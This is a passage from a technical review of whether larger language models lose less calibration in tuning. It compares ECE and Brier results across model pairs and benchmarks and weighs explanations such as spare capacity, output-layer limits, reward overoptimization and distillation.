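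In a second condition, Chhikara listed the right answer alongside three plausible wrong ones, hoping that considering alternatives would reduce overconfidence. On SimpleQA, this cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.450 to 0.037 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.750 to 0.320. However, most of the improvement came from the questions becoming easier. Across the four models in the table, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 38 to 43 points, while implied confidence fell by only 3 to 9 points.

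On TriviaQA, by contrast, the options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Inflated confidence, which is Chhikara's explanation, cannot fully account for this. GPT-4o got only 4.45% of these questions wrong, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.0445 to the ECE. The rest, nearly half, must come from underconfidence. Comparing ECEs on easy questions may therefore mean comparing one model's overconfidence with another's underconfidence.

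### Pairs from one developer and generation

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for a confidence percentage with every answer. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the full set three times.

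Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, but each sells a larger and a smaller version. The table again lists the smaller model first.

| Models | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Opus 4.5 | 70.8% / 74.5% | 0.183 / 0.149 | 0.110 / 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.6 | 69.0% / 76.0% | 0.145 / 0.103 | 0.096 / 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Pro | 60.6% / 69.4% | 0.227 / 0.213 | 0.188 / 0.198 |
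| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite / Pro Preview | 55.3% / 82.7% | 0.367 / 0.103 | 0.344 / 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Nano / GPT-5 | 70.5% / 76.6% | 0.133 / 0.117 | 0.083 / 0.067 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated because they have lower Brier scores within each generation. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The part of it that depends only on accuracy, $a(1-a)$, is 0.026 lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Flash, although the whole score is only 0.014 lower. The same is true of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, with 0.029 and 0.016. In both pairs, the rest of the score was slightly worse for the larger model. Accuracy accounts for about half of Opus 4.5's advantage, three quarters of Opus 4.6's and two fifths of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

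The ECE results are mixed. The larger model had the higher ECE in the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 pairs, although the Gemini difference is no larger than the variation between runs. With 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.07, so the lowest figures in the table may be mostly noise. Only the gap between the two Gemini 3.1 models is too large for noise to explain. Flash-Lite's confidence was near 25% or above 80% on nearly all its answers and had little relation to whether they were right.

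Two other factors complicate comparisons by size. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so its ECE measures a different fault from Flash-Lite's. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, often because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers scored such replies as random guesses at 25% confidence, which are calibrated by design, so a model looks better calibrated if it refuses questions on which it would have been overconfident.

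The amount of reasoning mattered about as much as size. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting. At low effort it scored slightly worse than GPT-5 Nano, although the difference is well within the variation between runs. Whether GPT-5 beats the smaller model can therefore depend on the reasoning effort the user chooses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by experts. The data company Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for it that includes each model's calibration error, based on the model's stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does and is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

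The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces these results from the leaderboard of 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% |
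| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Across the eight models, accuracy and calibration error have a correlation of −0.94. Calibration error is about 0.9 points lower for each additional percentage point of accuracy. If all the models had the same average confidence and were overconfident at every confidence level, it would be 1 point lower. The pattern is therefore close to what higher accuracy alone would produce.

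This contrasts with the flat relationship that Plaut and colleagues reported. They measured option probability instead of stated confidence, and their questions were much easier. The table also has only eight models, each from a different developer, so no pair of them can isolate the effect of size.

Differences between developers remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 11 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a slightly higher calibration error, which suggests that it was considerably more confident. Calibration errors of 46% to 50% are very large, so even the best models on the list were far too confident on questions this hard.

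Mistakes in the answer key may exaggerate that overconfidence. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse in July 2025 suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a correct answer given with high confidence counts as an overconfident error. This would affect accurate models most, because they give more correct answers that could be marked wrong.

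Accuracy on the exam has risen since February. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. If the newer models were only as confident as the older ones, their higher accuracy alone would lower their calibration error.

### Overconfidence at the frontier of difficulty

A model that is accurate on ordinary benchmarks can still badly misjudge its chances of solving open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of finding a proof or disproof. Its average stated probability of success was 61.7%, but its observed success rate was 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have given a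 better Brier score of 0.092.

The way the model chose the problems probably contributed to the gap. If its estimates were right on average but noisy, picking the conjectures with high estimates would favour those it had overestimated. A perfectly calibrated model's estimates would be right at every level, so choosing problems this way would not create a gap. The result therefore does show miscalibration, but the gap might be a different size on problems chosen by someone else. The study also can't show whether scale helped, because it included no smaller model.

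*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) offers one reason why accuracy explains so much of the variation in these errors. It tested six frontier models on a narrow task, identifying an author's age from a written answer. In five of the six, stated confidence either did not predict whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. But average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was closer to a fixed trait of each model than to a judgement about a particular answer. If a model's confidence is fixed, its calibration error depends mainly on how hard the questions are for it.

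### Measures of coherence and risk wording

Other comparisons of small and large models use measures that resemble calibration error but test something else. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. The models had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their main score for likelihood is

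$$\text{score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log k}{\log 7}.$$

Here $J_{\max}$ is the number of pairs of events that a model described with different phrases, and $J$ is the number of those pairs in which the stronger phrase went to the more likely event, with ties counting half. The second factor penalizes a model that used only $k$ of the seven phrases.

Unlike an ECE, this score does not involve the models' confidence in their own answers, because the models were given the probabilities. Its first factor, like AUROC, depends only on order. The penalty also makes the score hard to interpret, because a model that used two phrases in perfect order would score 0.36, lower than the score of about 0.5 for a model that chose among all seven at random.

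GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, far above GPT-4.1 mini at 0.57. The five open models outside the Qwen3 family, each with at most 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.18 and 0.51. The two Qwen3 models are a better test of size, and their scores differed only slightly, at 0.70 for 4 billion parameters and 0.78 for 32 billion. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that scale alone may not be enough, but warn that they tested only one open model of about 32 billion parameters.

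They also compared the phrases with the probability ranges that experts attach to them, which comes closer to measuring calibration. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41. This is a large advantage in reporting a known probability, but a model with that advantage could still be overconfident about its own answers.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether models' confidence follows the rules of probability. One rule is that a model's confidence in answering a two-step question should not exceed its confidence in answering the second step once it has been given the answer to the first. The paper found no clear relationship between model size and most of its measures of this coherence.

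Their calibration results also show no steady trend with model size. They measured sampling agreement on 200 SimpleQA questions, with 16 samples per question at temperature 0.5. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.400 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.364 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.271 for Llama 3 8B and 0.365 for Llama 3.3 70B. These models come from three releases, so they differ in tuning as well as size. For Gemma, the error was 0.480 for a model of about 4 billion parameters and 0.507 for one of 27 billion.

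Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest calibration error for stated confidence, at zero, because it got every question wrong and put its confidence at 0%. On questions this hard, a small model can have a lower calibration error than a large one simply by stating 0% confidence in every answer.

Matta and colleagues make opposite claims about how model size affects sensitivity to wording. They say in one passage that smaller models are more sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and in another that sensitivity increases with size within Llama. Their detailed results support the second claim for Llama, where the average spread in sampling agreement between rephrasings of a question rose from 0.252 at 1 billion parameters to 0.625 at 70 billion. In Gemma, the larger model was less sensitive.

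The paper also compares Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that the chip company NVIDIA trained further with RLHF, but the starting model seems to have been aligned already. Its figures match those listed elsewhere in the paper for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is an aligned model. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. If so, the 0.040 drop in calibration error doesn't measure the effect of aligning a base model.

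The fall in AUROC is uncertain too. Llama 3 70B answered about 13% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Chhikara's test. At that rate, it would answer about 25 of 200 questions correctly, so each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.06.

### What the missing base models leave open

The two Llama 3 models have very different final ECEs on TriviaQA, but either could have lost more calibration in tuning. Only testing the base versions could settle such questions, and outsiders cannot test those of GPT, Claude or Gemini because they are not public. OpenAI published calibration figures from before and after tuning for GPT-4, but not for a smaller model. Large and small products may also differ in their tuning data, how long they reason and the tools they can use, and some products use more than one model. For example, the Claude Fable 5 result that Artificial Analysis lists for Humanity's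 Last Exam comes from a configuration that can fall back on Opus 4.8.

Someone choosing between products may not need to separate these causes, but they do need a measure that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses such a measure to compare small and frontier models on tasks in a computer terminal. Each model estimates its chance of success five times before it starts, and its overconfidence is the average estimate minus its success rate over repeated attempts. A negative result means the model succeeded more often than it predicted.

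Base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Yi are public, so researchers could measure how much calibration is lost in tuning by giving the base and chat models of each size the questions that Plaut and colleagues used. Their experiments on 12 open chat models took about three weeks on two graphics processors.

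## Proposed reasons why size could matter

Researchers have suggested several reasons why tuning might affect large and small models differently. A large model may have spare capacity to learn new behaviour, but it may also be more able to become overconfident. Training against a reward could change models of different sizes by different amounts, and developers may tune their small models in a different way from their large ones.

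| Explanation | Predicted effect of greater size | What the relevant experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Less calibration lost | Task performance and forgotten answers |
| Ability to become overconfident | More calibration lost | How much a remedy for overconfidence helped |
| Reward optimization | Little difference | Reward, and distance from the starting model |
| Different recipes | Either direction | Calibration after different tuning at one size |

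Only the experiments on the ability to become overconfident compared calibration across sizes, and they did so indirectly.

### Spare capacity

The capacity explanation comes from an experiment on task performance. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions. They then tested the models on kinds of task left out of the training, including factual questions and common-sense reasoning. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models but made the other three worse.

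Wei and colleagues suggest that the 40 tasks may have filled the whole capacity of the smaller models, while the larger ones had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. A small model might similarly overwrite the knowledge that kept its confidence in line with its accuracy, while a large one might keep it. This is an extrapolation, since Wei and colleagues did not measure calibration. They also trained all the models for 30,000 steps at the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that suits 137 billion parameters may be wrong for 2 billion, so these settings, rather than a lack of capacity, could have harmed the smaller models.

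Later work suggests that a model needs far fewer than 8 billion parameters to benefit. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a similar experiment with five sizes of the T5 model and up to about 1,800 tasks. Only the smallest, T5-Small, reached its best score on unseen tasks before training included the full set. The next size up, T5-Base, which has well under a billion parameters, was still improving. Capacity did seem to matter for the tasks included in training. Scores on those tasks peaked at around 200 tasks, and the larger models peaked later and declined less.

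RLHF produced a split like the one Wei and colleagues found. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no solved examples, and as well as before when it contained some.

Average scores can hide damage, because newly learned answers offset forgotten ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards. Some of these were only lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance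 is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are its accuracies. With four options, this is 4% for a model that goes from 60% to 70% accuracy, and 1% for one that goes from 80% to 85%. Without a correction, the more accurate model would seem to forget less simply because it guesses less.

After subtracting this share, Harmon and colleagues still found that larger models forgot less in instruction tuning. But the correction does not remove all the effects of chance. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model could answer differently the second time even without any training. If it has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it will go from right to wrong 16% of the time. Small models probably answer more questions inconsistently, so this noise could account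 for part of the trend.

Other studies of forgetting have found different results. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study of continual fine-tuning in which forgetting became worse as models grew. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent dependence on size in seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. It used the same training settings for every model, which makes its comparison cleaner than most. But it started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so its results concern further tuning on legal and medical material, not the step from a base model to an assistant.

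Forgetting may also be a poor guide to calibration. Thede and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused more forgetting than DPO, but in the comparison of three Mistral-7B versions, the DPO version was the one that was significantly miscalibrated. In the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning raised MMLU accuracy more in the small models than in the large ones, although the small models lost more calibration in their option probabilities. The gains were 6.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 for the 70-billion-parameter version, 5.3 and 1.8 for the small and large Qwen3 models, and 8.7 and 1.5 for Gemma 3. Part of the gain may come from handling the question format better, but there is no sign that the small models became overconfident because they had lost knowledge overall.

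### The ability to become overconfident

Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident. Their argument concerns the model's last step, which multiplies a list of $D$ numbers by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary $V$. The length of the list, $D$, is called the hidden size and is usually greater in larger models.

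The argument starts with a limit on the scores. If no number in the list is larger than $\sigma_h$ in absolute value, and the matrix stretches any list by a factor of at most $\sigma_C$, then the scores $u$ satisfy

$$\lVert u \rVert \le \rho\sqrt{D}, \qquad \rho = \sigma_C\,\sigma_h.$$

Limited scores restrict how far one token can stand out from the rest. The favourite token's probability is highest when all the other tokens share one low score. It is then

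$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (|V| - 1)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \exp\left(-\rho\sqrt{\frac{D\,|V|}{|V| - 1}}\right).$$

Huang and colleagues express the result as the minimum entropy, which is the entropy of the most concentrated distribution the model can produce. For a large vocabulary, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens and shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the hidden size. A larger hidden size therefore makes extreme confidence possible, although a larger vocabulary makes it harder.

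The next table shows the highest possible probability of a single token, calculated from the formula with an invented $\rho$ of 0.25.

| Hidden size | Vocabulary of 32,000 tokens | Vocabulary of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 72% | 39% |
| 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 8,192 | 99.9995% | 99.998% |

Nearly all of the change comes between the first two rows. Once the hidden size is large enough, the limit is so close to 100% that it no longer matters. The argument could therefore explain why very small models differ from the rest, but it predicts almost no difference between medium and large ones.

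The value of $\rho$ matters as much as the hidden size. Doubling it to 0.5 raises the limit for the model with a hidden size of 2,048 and 128,000 tokens from 39% to 99.998%. The argument gives no reason for $\rho$ to be the same in small and large models, and a small model could raise its $\rho$ by learning larger weights.

The limit restricts confidence even less on multiple-choice tests. It applies to a token's share of the whole vocabulary, but researchers often rescale the probabilities of the answer options to add up to 1, as Huang and colleagues did in their multilingual follow-up. With $\rho$ at 0.25 and a hidden size of 2,048, the bound on the scores would still allow one letter to have more than 99.99% of the combined probability of four answer letters. A model could be almost certain among the options even if it could never be certain among all tokens. In practice, Gemma 3 4B, a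 fairly small model, had an average confidence close to 100% on MMLU.

The main experimental support is that label smoothing helped Llama 3 8B more than the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The small models may have had less overconfidence to correct, but smoothing could also work less well in them for other reasons. They also appear to come from Llama 3.2, a later release than the 8B model, so they may differ from it in pre-training as well as size. Measuring how much calibration each model lost in tuning would be a more direct test.

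Huang and colleagues also compared small models with similar hidden sizes but different vocabularies. Smoothing changed Gemma 2B, which has the largest vocabulary, less than Llama 3.2 1B, as their theory predicts. But it changed the newer Gemma 2 2B a great deal. After tuning on Tulu3Mixture, smoothing lowered that model's ECE on MMLU from 0.341 to 0.020, and Llama 3 8B's from 0.050 to 0.012.

The paper attributes the exception to softcapping, a feature of Gemma 2 that squeezes the scores into a fixed range, and claims that softcapping lowers the minimum entropy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. Squeezing the scores should make $\rho$ smaller, which raises the minimum entropy and makes overconfidence harder.

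In the follow-up, Huang and colleagues report the entropy of the models' answer probabilities before and after tuning, which shows how much more concentrated each model's confidence became. After tuning on OpenHermes, entropy on the translated MMLU questions fell by 0.84 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.29 in Mistral 7B and 0.25 in Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model changed most, contrary to the prediction. Because that model is again Gemma 2, the result may reflect the family's design rather than the model's size. Small models without softcapping would make a fairer test.

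### Reward optimization

Because a reward model only approximates people's preferences, RLHF can reach a point after which a language model's responses keep scoring higher but people would like them less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It treated that model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and used those to train language models.

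They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model makes a response than the original did. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true score after reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

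The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score rises until $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls.

If larger language models exploited a reward model's mistakes more efficiently, their true score should peak after they had moved a shorter distance from their starting point. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also nearly equal for the two models. The larger model gained less from training and moved less far in the same number of steps.

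These findings predict roughly equal damage at both sizes, or slightly less in the larger model if developers train every size for the same number of steps. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and didn't measure calibration. Both models had already gone through supervised tuning, so the measured distance excludes any movement during that stage.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found reward models are often biased towards confident responses, whether or not the responses are correct. A language model that over-optimizes such a reward could plausibly become more confident without becoming more accurate.

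Two models can move the same distance in training and lose different amounts of calibration. Suppose two calibrated models answer questions with two options, one always at 60% confidence and the other always at 90%. If training moves each towards its preferred answer by a KL divergence of 0.1 per question, their confidence rises to 81% and 99.9%. Calibration error rises to 0.21 for the first model but only 0.10 for the second, which is almost the maximum possible because the second model is wrong on 10% of questions. The more accurate model would appear less affected by tuning, even though both moved equally far. In real training, much of the divergence may also come from changes in wording and style that do not affect confidence in an answer.

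*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares models of different sizes trained with methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. It reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a response. If a confident tone is also a simple feature, small models might learn to overuse it, and their stated confidence would then lose more calibration than that of larger models. This explanation is speculative and has little bearing on the probabilities that models assign to answer options.

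*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the size of the reward model, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human or simulated comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence allowed. With a fixed set of comparisons, allowing more divergence eventually stops improving the responses. Any damage to calibration beyond that point would bring no benefit. Developers who train different sizes to different distances could therefore create a difference in calibration that has little to do with size.

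### Different recipes for different sizes

Comparisons of released models can show a size effect even if size doesn't cause it. The Qwen3 developers, for example, trained their smaller models partly by distillation, so a comparison of small and large Qwen3 models may also be a comparison of training methods. The comparisons of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also used released models, so any difference in training between the small and large versions would be part of the measured effect.

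Distillation could make a small model's calibration look either worse or better. If a large model answers 83% of questions correctly at 97% confidence, its ECE is 0.14. A small model that copies that confidence but answers only 73% correctly has an ECE of 0.24. It appears to have lost more calibration in tuning, although its confidence came from the large model. Qwen3 4B and 30B did have nearly equal confidence and unequal accuracy, but any tuning that pushes models of all sizes towards the same confidence would produce that pattern.

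The opposite result is possible if the small model learns how well it can predict the large one. Cross-entropy training rewards calibrated predictions of the training text, which in distillation comes from the large model. Suppose the small model gives the same answer as the large one on 80% of questions and is 80% confident. If it is right on 73%, its ECE is 0.07, half the large model's. It would then be overconfident only because some of the answers it learned to predict are wrong.

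Differences in tuning data could have an equally large effect. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B had an ECE 0.075 higher after tuning on Alpaca than after tuning on OpenHermes, which is more than the 0.049 difference between the calibration losses of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. A developer who tuned a small model on data like Alpaca and a large one on data like OpenHermes could produce the larger Llama model's whole apparent advantage.

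Using the same data at every size does not fully solve the problem, because researchers must still choose a learning rate. Wei and colleagues used the same rate for every size, which may have put some sizes at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues searched for the best rate for each model over a 40-fold range. Tuning the rate this way suits each model better but can move the models very different amounts from their bases. Running both versions and reporting each tuned model's divergence from its base would show whether the choice of learning rate changes the trend.

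Thede and colleagues' design would be a good starting point for such a test because it uses the same data and settings for models of many sizes. Researchers could start from base models and measure ECE before and after tuning. This would allow a direct comparison of the capacity explanation and the one based on the ability to become overconfident, since they predict opposite trends as size increases.
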